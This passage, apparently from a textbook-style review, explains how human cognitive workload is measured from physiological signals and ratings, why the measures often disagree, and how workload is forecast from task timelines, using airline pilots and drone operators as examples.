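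The combined score was significantly associated with features of the heart signal in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues call the score a behavioural proxy, not a direct measure of workload. One advantage is that an engineer can see which behaviours produced it. If it rose because the worker kept searching for parts, better labels on the bins might help. But when a worker's hands are still, he can be either confused or waiting for the robot.

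### Eight methods in one cockpit

Studies that record many signals from the same people allow a fairer comparison of those signals. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. In an adapted n-back task, the pilots heard heading commands and entered the one from *n* commands earlier. They also corrected the altitude when it drifted. The pilots completed two five-minute blocks at each difficulty level, from 0-back to 3-back.

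Four levels make six possible pairs. The table shows how many pairs each measure could tell apart across the group.

| Measure | Pairs distinguished (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Workload rating after each block | 6 |
| Deoxygenated haemoglobin, left front of the brain | 5 |
| Heart rate | 4 |
| Theta at the front midline | 3 |
| Skin conductance | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 1 |
| Alpha | 0 |
| Gaze movements between displays | 0 |

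Heart rate was about 8 beats per minute higher in the 3-back task than in the 0-back task. The average time between beats distinguished the two tasks equally well, but it carries almost the same information as heart rate. Several measures of how much the time between beats varied showed no effect.

A signal that distinguishes two load levels must also put them in the right order. Oxygenated haemoglobin on the right side of the brain separated three pairs, but it fell sharply from 0-back to 1-back and then rose again at 2-back. Hamann and colleagues suspect contamination, partly because oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin did not always move in opposite directions as they should. They suggest that infrared light from the eye-tracking glasses may have interfered with the haemoglobin measurements.

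The alpha result conflicts with an earlier group analysis of the data Hogervorst and colleagues used, in which alpha changed with n-back level and theta did not. Hamann and colleagues think frequent switching between the two cockpit tasks hid the effect on alpha. The most informative signal seems to depend on the task.

Results were similarly mixed in a broader review, *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which covered 91 studies with a median of 16 participants. Pupil size had a significant relationship with workload in 79% of the studies that tested it, theta in 75%, heart rate in 67% and alpha in 59%. These percentages do not show how large the effects were, and they may be too high because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

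### From raw signal to estimate

A significant difference between group averages does not give the drone company an estimate for one operator at 10:42. For that, developers need a series of processing steps. Xu and colleagues, who recorded 35 pilots in a real Cessna 172, used roughly these:

1. A chest strap recorded heartbeats, and a wristband recorded skin conductance and skin temperature.
2. Software flagged unusable stretches of data.
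3. It cut the recordings into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 10 seconds.
4. For each window, it calculated up to 102 *features*, such as average heart rate and the number of skin-conductance peaks.
5. It rescaled the features for each pilot, to remove differences such as a naturally fast pulse.
6. A *classifier*, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, used the features to separate high from low workload, with the pilots' ratings as labels.
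7. The software combined the outputs for all the windows in a flight segment into one answer, high or low.

EEG data needs the most careful cleaning because the brain's signals are tiny. Hamann and colleagues removed frequencies outside 0.5 to 40 Hz and filtered out interference from the 50 Hz mains supply. They then used independent component analysis, which separates a recording into sources that vary independently, and deleted the sources that matched eye movements. Experts made some of these decisions by hand after the session. A live system would have to automate them, and its data would probably be less clean.

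Data loss also varies with what the operator is doing. In the Cessna, 91.2% of heart-data windows were usable overall, but only 87.1% during take-off, so an estimator may have the least usable data when the operator is busiest.

An alternative to hand-picked features is *end-to-end learning*, in which a neural network receives the signal with little processing and finds useful patterns itself. This takes a lot of data. Xu and colleagues avoided it because windows from one pilot resemble each other, so their effective sample was about 35 people, however many windows they cut. Even hand-picked features can be too numerous. One of their models for detecting stress scored 0.611 with the best 10 skin-conductance features and 0.444 with all 28. (The score, *macro F1*, takes account of both missed and false detections in each category. Guessing gives about 0.5.)

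Adding sensors doesn't always improve estimates of load. Hogervorst and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 14 people on the early part of a session and tested it on the last part. With two-minute segments of EEG and eye data, the models distinguished high from low load a little over 90% of the time. With data from a single electrode at the back of the head, accuracy was 86%, which was not significantly worse. The drone company might reasonably prefer one electrode to a full cap and an eye tracker.

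Some researchers estimate load with a formula instead of a classifier. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes an index for people who control robot arms remotely. It combines skin-conductance peaks, blink rate and facial temperature. Such a formula needs no labelled training data, but its designers still have to show that the index measures load and not just arousal.

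### Window length and delay

Longer windows give steadier estimates because random variation averages out. Quadrupling the number of independent readings halves the random error, but successive heartbeats are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

A longer window makes the software slower to detect a change. Suppose a gust hits and the operator's heart rate jumps from 70 to 80 beats per minute, and the software issues a warning when the average over the window reaches 75. With a 30-second window, the warning comes after 15 seconds, when half the window contains the new rate. With a two-minute window, it comes after a minute.

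A long averaging window can hide short peaks. If the heart rate rises from 70 to 80 for 20 seconds and then returns to 70, a 30-second average peaks at 76.7 and triggers the warning, while a two-minute average peaks at 71.7 and does not. Updating the estimate more often does not solve this, because a two-minute average that refreshes every second still consists mostly of old data.

A measurement window of many minutes works for comparing two displays after a shift, but it is too long for software that has to take over a drone in time.

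### Why live systems can't normalise over a whole session

A heart rate of 82 might be high for one operator and low for another. *Normalisation* expresses each reading relative to the person's own range. Xu and colleagues used a version that extreme readings hardly affect:

*z* = (reading − median) / (1.4826 × *MAD*)

*MAD*, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a person's readings from her median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose operator A has a median of 70 and a *MAD* of 4 over her shift, and operator B has a median of 88 and a *MAD* of 6. A reading of 82 gives a *z* of 2.0 for A and −0.7 for B.

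The formula needs the median of the whole shift, which nobody knows until the shift is over. Suppose A's first ten minutes are calm, with a median of 66 and a *MAD* of 3. If her heart rate then reaches 82, a live system would calculate a *z* of 3.6 instead of the 2.0 calculated from the whole shift. With a threshold of 2.5, the live system would raise an alarm, but the analysis after the shift would not flag the reading. Xu and colleagues note that their normalisation suits analysis after a flight and would need adapting for real-time use.

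Developers have several substitutes. They can record a few minutes of rest before the shift, but a resting person's signals may differ from those of someone working calmly. They can use earlier shifts, but sleep, coffee and sensor position vary from day to day. They can also keep updating the median during the shift, but a long gust then gradually shifts the median, and the estimated load falls while the operator is still struggling.

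Normalising over the session also sets the median *z* to zero on every shift, so a shift that was demanding from start to finish can look the same as one that was easy throughout.

### What else changes the signals

The table lists common confounds, which are other causes that a model could mistake for changes in load.

| Cause | How it shows in the data | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
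| Brighter screen or room | Pupils narrow | Light sensor near the eyes |
| Walking or lifting | Heart rate and skin conductance rise | Motion sensor |
| Speaking or clenching the jaw | Bursts of fast activity in the EEG; speech also changes breathing and so heart rate variability | Microphone, muscle sensor |
| Blinking | Large, slow waves in the EEG, strongest near the forehead | Eye tracker |
| Stress | Heart rate and skin conductance rise, pupils widen | Separate stress rating |
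| Fatigue | Theta and often alpha rise, drowsy people blink more and their saccades slow down | Sleepiness rating, time since the start |
| Hot room | Skin conductance and skin temperature rise | Thermometer |

Subtracting the direct effect of light on pupil size may not fully correct for brightness. In the listening experiments of *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition*, room brightness also affected the size of the pupil's response to effort. A developer could measure how much an operator's pupils shrink when the map brightens and subtract that, but the same mental effort could still produce different amounts of widening in a dark control room and a bright one.

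Physical effort can hide the effect of mental load as well as imitate it. Marchand and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of people using artificial limbs and exoskeletons, and only one found a significant effect with skin measures. They suggest that physical work, such as walking, may have masked the effect of mental load. Researchers can reduce this problem in the laboratory by restricting movement. Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2020) told people who were guiding a group of ground robots with a drone to keep as still as possible (*Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*). A supervisor who has to answer a radio and talk to colleagues can't keep still for a whole shift.

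Stress is hard to separate from load because the two often occur together. The Cessna pilots' ratings of workload and stress had a correlation of 0.63. But an operator anxiously watching one damaged drone fly back may have a racing heart and plenty of spare capacity, so taking work away from her would not help much.

Fatigue is the most awkward confound when estimating load in supervisors, who spend long periods with little to do. Theta rises with both load and fatigue. Alpha usually falls with load and rises with fatigue, but Nilsson and colleagues cite driving studies in which a demanding mental task raised both rhythms, so a rise in both does not necessarily mean that the operator is tired.

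Tiredness and other slow changes can also confound experiments. In the Cessna, skin temperature changed steadily with flight time, and every pilot flew the manoeuvres in the same order, so a model could have used temperature to identify the manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by labelling a segment as high workload only if the rating was higher than expected for that pilot and that manoeuvre. Suppose a pilot rates a steep turn at 7 and her average rating is 5. If the other pilots average 4.5 for steep turns and 4.9 overall, her expected rating is 5 + 4.5 − 4.9 = 4.6, so the turn counts as high workload.

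Extra sensors can reveal a confound but can't always remove it. If every gust coincides with a burst of radio calls, the recordings contain no examples of load without speech, and no analysis can fully separate their effects.

### Recent results with pilots and drone operators

With those strict labels, the best workload model in the Cessna study had a macro F1 of 0.598 for pilots whose data it had never used, somewhat better than guessing. When Xu and colleagues trained and tested on different windows from the same pilot, the best score was 0.791, but those windows could overlap or come from the same manoeuvre. When they instead held out a whole manoeuvre, the best score fell to 0.388, although this figure is very uncertain because there were only four manoeuvres per pilot. The way researchers split the data can apparently affect the score more than their choice of sensor.

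*Cross-Subject Cognitive State Assessment for Unmanned System Operators* (2025) reports far higher scores. Ten people aged 22 to 24 used voice commands to guide 50 simulated drones past radar zones while solving arithmetic problems. A neural network classified five-second windows of EEG as low, medium or high load with 98.76% accuracy, using the correlations between 20 electrodes. The load labels combined NASA-TLX ratings with performance.

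There is good reason to doubt that this accuracy would hold for a new operator. The abstract describes dividing each participant's data into training and test sets, but the results section describes testing on people left out of training. A new window started every half second, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their data. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, the network was tested partly on data it had been trained on. Participants also spoke commands and typed answers, with less time per problem at the harder levels, so some of the signal may have come from muscles. Cleaning would probably have removed only part of that.

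Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tried to predict load a few minutes ahead. Sixty-four people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft for 52.5 minutes, moving between two workstations while wearing heart, eye, muscle and motion sensors. Existing models used the sensor data to estimate several types of current load, including cognitive, visual and auditory. Giolando and Adams then trained a neural network to predict future load from the recent history of all these estimates, and tested it on people left out of its training.

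The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and labelled cognitive load. "No change" means assuming that load will stay as it is.

| Prediction for | No change | 30 s of history | 240 s of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute ahead | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 4 minutes ahead | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

A longer history clearly helped, and a warning one minute ahead would give software time to act. But the labels came from a model of the task rather than from the participants, so the correlations measure how well the network predicted the planned demand. Giolando and Adams also found a strong pattern that repeated every 240 seconds. The network may have used this pattern for its longest predictions, but a real shift does not follow such a fixed schedule.

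The estimate of cognitive load is open to a similar doubt because its inputs included heart rate and the noise level in the room. Busier periods had more radio messages and probably more walking between workstations, and both could have raised the estimate even in someone who found the work easy.

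## Checking whether the measures agree

If the drone operator's rating, her response time to a buzz and her pulse all reflect her cognitive load, they should agree on when it is high. *Convergent validity* is the extent to which different measures of the same thing agree. Measures of cognitive load often lack it, so a model can match one criterion measure closely and another hardly at all.

A researcher can test whether two measures agree by checking whether both change when she raises the task load, whether people with high readings on one also have high readings on the other, or whether the two rise and fall together in one person during a shift. Measures that pass one of these tests can fail the others.

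### Association, insensitivity and dissociation

The psychologist Peter Hancock sorts the possible results into associations, insensitivities and dissociations. Suppose the company increases the number of drones from two to six, and the operator's workload rating rises from 35 to 60. A second measure could then do any of the following:

- *Association:* her average response time to the buzz rises from 450 to 600 milliseconds, so both measures indicate more load.
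- *Insensitivity:* her heart rate stays at 72 beats per minute.
- *Dissociation:* her average response time falls from 620 to 520 milliseconds, which suggests less load. Perhaps she was half asleep with only two drones to watch.

Hamann and colleagues' study of airline pilots in the A320 simulator is an example of insensitivity. The pilots' average rating rose from 1.2 to 4.0 on a five-point scale between the easiest and hardest n-back tasks, but the time they took to correct the altitude did not change significantly. Gorin and colleagues describe a dissociation in a language-comprehension task in virtual reality, where people's pupils narrowed at the hardest level while their ratings of mental demand kept rising.

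An insensitivity may only mean that a sensor is noisy or that people compensated by trying harder. A dissociation seems to be stronger evidence against a single load, which cannot rise and fall at once, but a single load could still produce one because some measures reverse direction at one end of their range. For example, pupils can narrow in overload, and responses to a buzz can slow in boredom.

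People's motives can also make the measures disagree. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, found that when people devote more mental resources to a task, they perform better but also rate their workload higher. If the drone company paid a bonus for punctual deliveries, its operators might do better work and report a higher load. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* warns that pilots may instead understate how demanding a task was if they fear the consequences of admitting it.

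### An experiment with 150 people

The most thorough test of agreement is in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015). In the study, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, which drove itself through a town. In a threat detection task, they looked for hostile people in the vehicle's video feed. In a change detection task, they watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved.

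Each participant completed four scenarios. Two contained a single task, and the other two combined both tasks, with a constant event rate in one task and a varying rate in the other. Each scenario had three event rates, which gave 12 sets of readings per person. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each one.

The researchers recorded EEG, heartbeats, eye movements and pupils throughout. They used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed through arteries that supply it.

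Many of these measures responded to task load, but different changes in the task affected different measures. In *Physiological and Subjective Assessment for Training in Emergent Environments* (2015), Matthews and Reinerman-Jones compare the results with two other simulations. In one, 68 students supervised either two or six drones, with more time pressure in the harder version. In the other, 81 people worked at the controls of a simulated nuclear power plant, and the most demanding task was to watch a gauge for five minutes.

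| Harder condition | Rise in NASA-TLX | Bodily changes that suggest more load | Bodily changes that suggest less load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection instead of threat detection | 16.1 | Heart rate variability fell; frontal blood oxygen, frontal theta and a pupil index rose | Beta, a fast EEG rhythm, fell |
| Two tasks instead of one | 10.0 | Fixations became shorter | None |
| Six drones instead of two | 16.7 | Fast EEG rhythms rose | Heart rate variability rose |
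| Watching a gauge instead of other plant tasks | 4.9 | Frontal blood oxygen rose | Fast EEG rhythms and heart rate fell; alpha rose |

In the 2015 paper, a ratio of theta to alpha also distinguished one task from two. Matthews and Reinerman-Jones caution that the comparisons depend on how strongly each experiment changed the task and how small an effect it could detect, so a missing entry does not prove that a measure is useless. Those limits less easily explain why heart rate variability changed in opposite directions. A developer who had learned from the ground vehicle results that variability falls with load would have mistaken its rise in the six-drone condition for lower load.

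### No general factor

Matthews and colleagues then asked whether people with high readings on one measure also had high readings on the others. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Here are some of the correlations Matthews gives in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Blood oxygen, left and right front of the brain | 0.68 |
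| EEG theta and EEG alpha | 0.68 |
| Speed of blood flow, left and right | 0.61 |
| EEG theta and time between heartbeats | −0.29 |
| Heart rate variability and blood oxygen (left) | −0.02 |
| NASA-TLX and heart rate variability | 0.11 |
| NASA-TLX and EEG theta | 0.14 |

Measures from the same sensor tended to agree, but those from different sensors mostly did not. No bodily measure had a correlation above 0.19 with the NASA-TLX.

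*Factor analysis* identifies a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain a set of correlations. A measure's *loading* on a factor is the strength of the link between them. If a single workload factor explained the correlations between the bodily measures, each measure should have had a sizeable loading on it. The analysis instead found five factors, one for each type of sensor. For example, the three EEG rhythms had loadings of 0.73 to 0.90 on the EEG factor, but none above 0.10 in size on the factors for blood oxygen, blood flow and the eyes. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern and advises caution when assessing an individual operator.

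Random error cannot explain such weak correlations. Across the task conditions, the measures had reliabilities of 0.857 to 0.997. Random error shrinks a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Even with two measures at the bottom of that range, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.51.

Lasting differences between people recur in all 12 readings, so they increase a measure's reliability while weakening its correlation with other measures. For example, one person may use the top of the rating scale for everything, and another may have a naturally strong alpha rhythm. The EEG results suggest that much of the variation between people had little to do with load. Theta usually rises with load and alpha usually falls, yet people with strong theta also tended to have strong alpha.

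Several smaller studies also found poor agreement. Vreede (2018), in *Mental workload measurement*, tested 20 tugboat captains in a simulator and found correlations that did not point to a single kind of workload. Few of the measures responded to task load, so the study could not show whether the problem was the scenarios or the idea of workload. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, about infantry squad leaders, is closer to the ground-vehicle result because its measures were sensitive to task load but still did not agree well enough. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) found limited, context-dependent agreement between EEG estimates and ratings for people reading charts and other visualisations.

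### How averages can agree when individuals do not

Measures can all respond to task load without correlating with each other, because responsiveness and correlation involve different comparisons. Suppose four drone operators each supervise three drones and then six.

| Operator | Rating, 3 drones | Rating, 6 drones | Response time, 3 drones (ms) | Response time, 6 drones (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
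| Ana | 30 | 40 | 550 | 600 |
| Ben | 40 | 70 | 450 | 500 |
| Carl | 50 | 80 | 450 | 600 |
| Dina | 60 | 70 | 550 | 700 |
| Average | 45 | 65 | 500 | 600 |

Both averages rise, and so do both readings for every operator. But the correlation between the operators' ratings and response times is exactly zero with three drones and with six, and so is the correlation between the rise in ratings and the rise in response times. A researcher who only compared the two conditions would conclude that the measures agree.

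The company might want to relieve whoever is under the most load with six drones. The ratings suggest that this is Carl, but the response times suggest that it is Dina, so the company can't use the averages to decide.

Pooling data across conditions can make the measures seem to agree much more than they do. The table's eight pairs of readings, treated as one set, have a correlation of 0.38, entirely because both averages are higher with six drones. If the six-drone condition had added another 20 points to every rating and another 100 milliseconds to every response time, the pooled correlation would have been 0.71, but the correlation across operators within each condition would still have been zero.

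Pooling data from very different conditions probably accounts for some of the strong correlations in the literature. *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between NASA-TLX scores and heart rate variability, and puts the usual range at 0.10 to 0.30. It attributes the high figures mainly to pooling 90 observations from three sharply different levels of crowding.

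The example also shows that a zero correlation between people proves little. All four operators' loads may have increased, while their reflexes and rating habits hid any agreement between the measures about who had the highest load. Following each person over time is a better test, and Matthews, De Winter and Hancock say the evidence for agreement may be stronger within individuals.

### Is cognitive load one thing?

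Some researchers conclude from this that "cognitive load" covers several distinct things. Others regard it as a convenient label for whatever a particular procedure measures, and a third group still expects better instruments to reveal a single quantity.

Besides the weak correlations, differences in bodily changes from one simulation to the next also suggest that cognitive load is several things. A single load should affect the same measures in roughly the same way whenever a task gets harder. A plausible reason for the differences is that even staying alert for a rare event involves separate brain systems for keeping the task in mind, directing attention and signalling that more effort is needed, and activity in these systems need not rise and fall together.

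The measures also contain different information. In the ground-vehicle experiment, bodily measures accounted for about 24% of the variation between people in change-detection accuracy, and questionnaires accounted for another 15%. If both had been measuring the same load, the questionnaires should have added little.

Someone who thinks load is a single quantity could object that most of this evidence compares different people or different tasks. When Matthews and colleagues analysed how much each person's readings changed between low and high load, heart rate variability and frontal blood oxygen formed a common factor, which they tentatively called effort. This partly supports a shared response, but the factor covers only two kinds of measure, and one of them changed in the unexpected direction with six drones.

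Those who treat load as a label take the operational view and judge a score by what it predicts, while those who take the representational view judge it by whether it stands for a real quantity. Joost De Winter argues in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) that concepts such as workload belong towards the operational end of a range between these views. On the operational view, a NASA-TLX score is just what people marked on the form, as processed by the researcher.

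On this view, measures can disagree because they come from very different procedures, such as marking a form after a drive, passing a weak current through the fingers and pressing a button at a beep. A car's software could also learn to predict driver errors from sensor data without calculating a workload score.

Critics object that this confuses what researchers measure with how they measure it. One of them, Sidney Dekker, called it an "ethical cop-out". The more pressing problem for developers is that if a score has no meaning beyond its procedure, they have little reason to expect it to predict errors in a new task and have to test it again each time.

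Some workload scores also predict performance poorly. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock list ten correlations between overall NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, and only four showed significantly worse performance at higher workload. People's ratings of their own performance were significantly related to their actual performance in seven of ten cases. The overall score may still predict other things that matter, such as whether an operator can take on another task.

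There is some reason for optimism about measurement, because many of its faults could be fixed. Movement and lighting contaminate bodily signals, and many studies are too small. Researchers often compare a person's heart rate with a resting baseline but rarely collect a baseline for ratings, even though people may differ in how demanding they find a trivial task. People also judge their own effort oddly. In one driving simulator study, participants reported less effort when the lanes were wider, although they drove considerably faster.

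Matthews, De Winter and Hancock imagine people who can report their mental states expertly, sensors that track many brain areas precisely, and tests that show exactly how people divide their mental resources. They doubt that even these measures would agree closely enough to be interchangeable, because feeling busy, responding physically and dividing mental resources are different things. They accept, however, that current evidence cannot rule out a single load underlying all three measures.

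That caution seems right, but developers have to work with the measures available now, treating each as evidence about something narrower than load in general. Ratings may largely reflect how people think they are coping. In the ground-vehicle experiment, NASA-TLX scores correlated at 0.61 with a questionnaire measure of distress, far more strongly than with any bodily signal. A model that learns to predict ratings may therefore learn to detect distress, whether or not the operator has spare capacity.

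### When two criterion measures disagree

Suppose a developer's model predicts drone operators' ratings well but their response times badly, and the two measures disagree. She should check the simple explanations first. A rating may cover a 30-minute shift and a response time only a few seconds of it, so she should compare them over the same period. She should also check that each measure gives consistent readings and changes with task load.

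How to compare the measures depends on the model's purpose. If the company is choosing between two displays, the most important check is whether the measures rank the displays in the same order. For software that relieves individual operators, the measures must rise and fall together within each person. A correlation pooled across people and conditions is not evidence that they do.

If the disagreement persists, the purpose should also determine which measure counts most. Response times bear more directly on whether an operator can handle another drone, while ratings bear more directly on whether the operator would tolerate the job for eight hours. The developer should choose before she sees the model's results, or she will be tempted to pick the measure that makes the model look best. Abich (2013), in *Investigating The Universality And Comprehensive Ability Of Measures*, found no measure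 or set of measures that suited every task and recommended choosing a set for each task.

Averaging the two measures into one label is usually a mistake. If an operator's rating rises by one standard deviation while her response time falls by one, the average does not change, and the model is trained as if neither measure had changed. Keeping both labels and reporting the model's performance against each is better.

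If two criterion measures barely agree, no model can predict both very well. When their correlation is *r*, the highest correlation a model can achieve with both at once is √((1 + *r*) / 2). With *r* = 0.2, that is about 0.77.

How the measures disagree can suggest what to check next. Low ratings with slow responses may mean that the operator is bored, or that she doesn't want her manager to know she is struggling. High ratings with fast responses may mean that she is frustrated, or that she is answering every buzz while the drones wait. A sleepiness rating, confidential questionnaires and a record of how long the drones waited would help distinguish these explanations.

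The developer can also test which measure better predicts an outcome the company cares about, such as missed alerts. Until then, she should describe her model by the measure it predicts. If its AUROC is 0.80 against ratings and 0.55 against response times, she can say that it predicts how demanding operators will find their work, but not that it detects when they are running out of spare capacity.

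## Forecasting load from the task itself

A company still designing its control room has no operators to fit with sensors, but it knows what tasks they will have to do. Several kinds of model forecast cognitive load from those tasks. Forecasting early is appealing because problems cost more to fix later. *Development and Proof of Concept of a Predictive Model of Flight Deck Cognitive Workload* (Harris and Scott, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that a problem costing £1 to fix early in a design costs £10 during detailed development and £100 once the system is in use.

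A task description specifies only the task load. To predict cognitive load from it, a modeller needs a theory of how people cope with the task's demands. The pool and bottleneck accounts of capacity have each led to a family of models.

### Multiple resource theory

If all tasks drew on one pool, a radio call would interfere with watching a map just as much as an equally demanding text message would. Multiple resource theory predicts less interference from the call, because the operator hears it while her eyes stay on the map. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, sets out four distinctions between resources:

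- *Stage:* perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response.
- *Code:* spatial material, such as a map, uses different resources from words.
- *Modality:* hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- *Visual channel:* focal vision, which people need for reading and recognising objects, uses different resources from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and helps them keep their bearings.

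Wickens wanted distinctions that had parallels in brain anatomy and matched choices designers face, such as whether to use a keyboard or voice commands. Tasks that differ on these distinctions are easier to combine, but they can still interfere with each other. For example, watching a map and listening to a call both involve perception.

In a simple version of the model, the modeller scores a pair of tasks by giving each task 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. She then adds a point for each of the four dimensions on which both tasks need the same resource, so the total can range from 0 to 8. If the drone operator watches the map (1) while listening to an easy radio call (1), the total is 3, because both tasks use the same stage of processing, perceiving or thinking. If she instead plans a difficult route (2) while watching the map, the tasks share that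 stage and the spatial code, and the total is 5.

Wickens describes a driving-simulator test of a slightly modified version of the model. People drove on three kinds of road, which differed in traffic and curvature, while doing an extra task that they either heard, saw at head height or saw lower down. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much doing both tasks impaired responses to hazards, and 92% of the variation in how much it impaired the extra task. However, there were only nine conditions to predict, and the model predicted lane keeping poorly. One reason was that it left out ambient vision, which lets drivers stay in lane while glancing down. Another was that drivers prioritized lane keeping, and the model's score for a pair of tasks does not indicate which one will suffer.

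These results concern performance, and the theory may be less useful for forecasting load. Wickens argues that it becomes important only when several tasks together exceed a person's capacity, because it then helps predict how badly performance will suffer. While the person has capacity to spare, total demand matters more than conflicts between tasks. The model also predicts only relative differences, such as which of two displays will cause more interference, and has no threshold above which load is unacceptable.

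### Scoring one minute of the operator's job

*Timeline analysis* extends this kind of scoring to a whole job. The simplest version divides the time that the tasks require by the time available. If the operator has 45 seconds of work to do in a minute, the result is 0.75. Harris and Scott's method also takes account of what kind of work it is:

1. List the activities in order, with their durations, and note which ones overlap.
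2. Score each activity for controlling, gathering information, communicating, planning and checking. Each gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, and the sum is the activity's *input score*.
3. Assign the activity to one of 11 categories, such as visual-spatial or auditory-verbal.
4. If two activities overlap, look up their *conflict multiplier* in a table. The multipliers range from 1.1 to 2.0.
5. Score seven features of the environment, such as unpredictability and pace of change, at 0, 1 or 3 points each, and add them up.
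6. Calculate the load for each stretch of the timeline and plot it.

The formulas for the last step are:

load from one activity = 1.5 × input score + environment

load from two activities = conflict multiplier × (input score A + input score B) + environment

Harris and Scott designed the method for pilots, but it is easy to try on the drone operator. Suppose a gust is approaching, and the environment scores 1 for both unpredictability and pace of change. The activity scores below are invented, but the conflict multipliers come from Harris and Scott's table.

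| Seconds | Activities | Input scores | Multiplier | Environment | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Watches the map | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 20–35 | Watches the map, listens to a weather call | 3 + 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 35–50 | Watches the map, plans a new route | 3 + 5 | 1.7 | 2 | 15.6 |
| 50–60 | Reports the new route by radio | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

The duration-weighted average over the minute is 9.75, and the peak is 15.6. The units are arbitrary, so neither number shows whether she is overloaded, but the company can use them to compare designs before building anything. If the weather report arrives as text instead of speech, the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 1.6 and the load in that stretch rises from 10.4 to 11.6. If software suggests a route, so that planning scores 1 instead of 5, the load during the 15 seconds of planning falls to 8.8 and the peak drops from 15.6 to 10.4.

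Because a single activity has a multiplier of 1.5, the forecast load can, oddly, fall when the operator has more to do. Harris and Scott introduced this multiplier because the method had tended to underestimate the load of single tasks in trials. A difficult visual search with an input score of 5 now counts as 7.5 on its own, before adding the environment. If the operator also has to listen for a simple warning tone with an input score of 1, the scores add up to 6, and a multiplier of 1.2 brings the load to 7.2.

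The method's results also depend on who does the scoring. In early trials, people assigned activities to categories inconsistently, particularly when an activity involved checking the state of a system. Harris and Scott cut the types of work from nine to five to make the scoring more reliable, and added categories for symbols such as warning lights, which are neither verbal nor truly spatial. Two experts could still score the same minute differently.

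### Flight-deck forecasts and pilots' ratings

Harris and Scott tested the method on a Boeing 777 landing in zero visibility, with the pilot steering by hand and software controlling the thrust. A senior captain supplied most of the information for the timeline. Two more pilots added to it and gave workload estimates. The pilots rated the main stages on the Bedford scale, with half points allowed, and a separate expert scored the activities for the model.

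Harris and Scott smoothed the forecasts by averaging them over ten successive activities. The smoothed values were about four times as high as the Bedford ratings and rose and fell at roughly the same points in the landing. This match is encouraging but weak evidence for a method that needs only a spreadsheet. Harris and Scott report no statistical test of it and call the work a proof of concept. The study covers one scenario and very few pilots, and smoothing can make two curves look more alike than they are. The pilots also did not give their ratings in real time during a flight. The comparison is therefore largely between two sets of expert judgements about how demanding each stage of a landing is, and these could agree even if both were wrong about the load at a given moment.

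Earlier results give some reason for caution. Harris and Scott cite a review of pilot models in which the average correlations between forecast and measured workload ranged from 0.21 to 0.61. Forecasts of performance were more accurate in a comparison by Sarno and Wickens, where several models accounted for 61% to 77% of the variation. The best was a timeline method that adds a penalty for simultaneous tasks without using multiple resource theory. Wickens, however, cites later work with Sarno to support modelling multiple resources instead of one. Detailed conflict tables may help with some combinations of tasks, but a developer should check whether they forecast better than a count of overlapping tasks.

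The theory is still in use. *Single Pilot Operations Model* (2026), for example, combines it with a mathematical model of randomly timed events to assess the load on a lone airline pilot during the approach to landing.

### Using task forecasts during a shift

The timeline of a landing is fairly predictable, but a drone operator's next ten minutes depend on the weather and traffic. Software can update the load forecast as these change. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a controller's upcoming tasks from current traffic. A second model then forecasts the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, so that software can offer help in advance.

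Cañas and colleagues distinguish between the resources a task demands, those the controller has available at that moment, and those she applies. A timeline score measures only the demand, so two controllers with the same traffic would get the same score even if one had just started work and the other was at the end of a night shift. Their model therefore includes time on task and sources of stress. In simulations with expert controllers, the results only partially supported the initial settings of the model's formulas, which Cañas and colleagues plan to refine.

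Developers sometimes use task forecasts as labels for training other models. *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated aircraft under low, normal and high workload. Before the experiment, researchers modelled the workload of each trial with IMPRINT Pro, a task-modelling program, and they used those forecasts as the "ground-truth" labels to train a sensor-based algorithm. An algorithm trained this way also learns any errors in the forecasts.

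### Utilisation and fan-out

Queueing models follow from the bottleneck account and use only times, instead of a difficulty score for each activity. *Utilisation* is the fraction of time an operator is busy, so an operator who spends 42 minutes of an hour dealing with drones has a utilisation of 70%.

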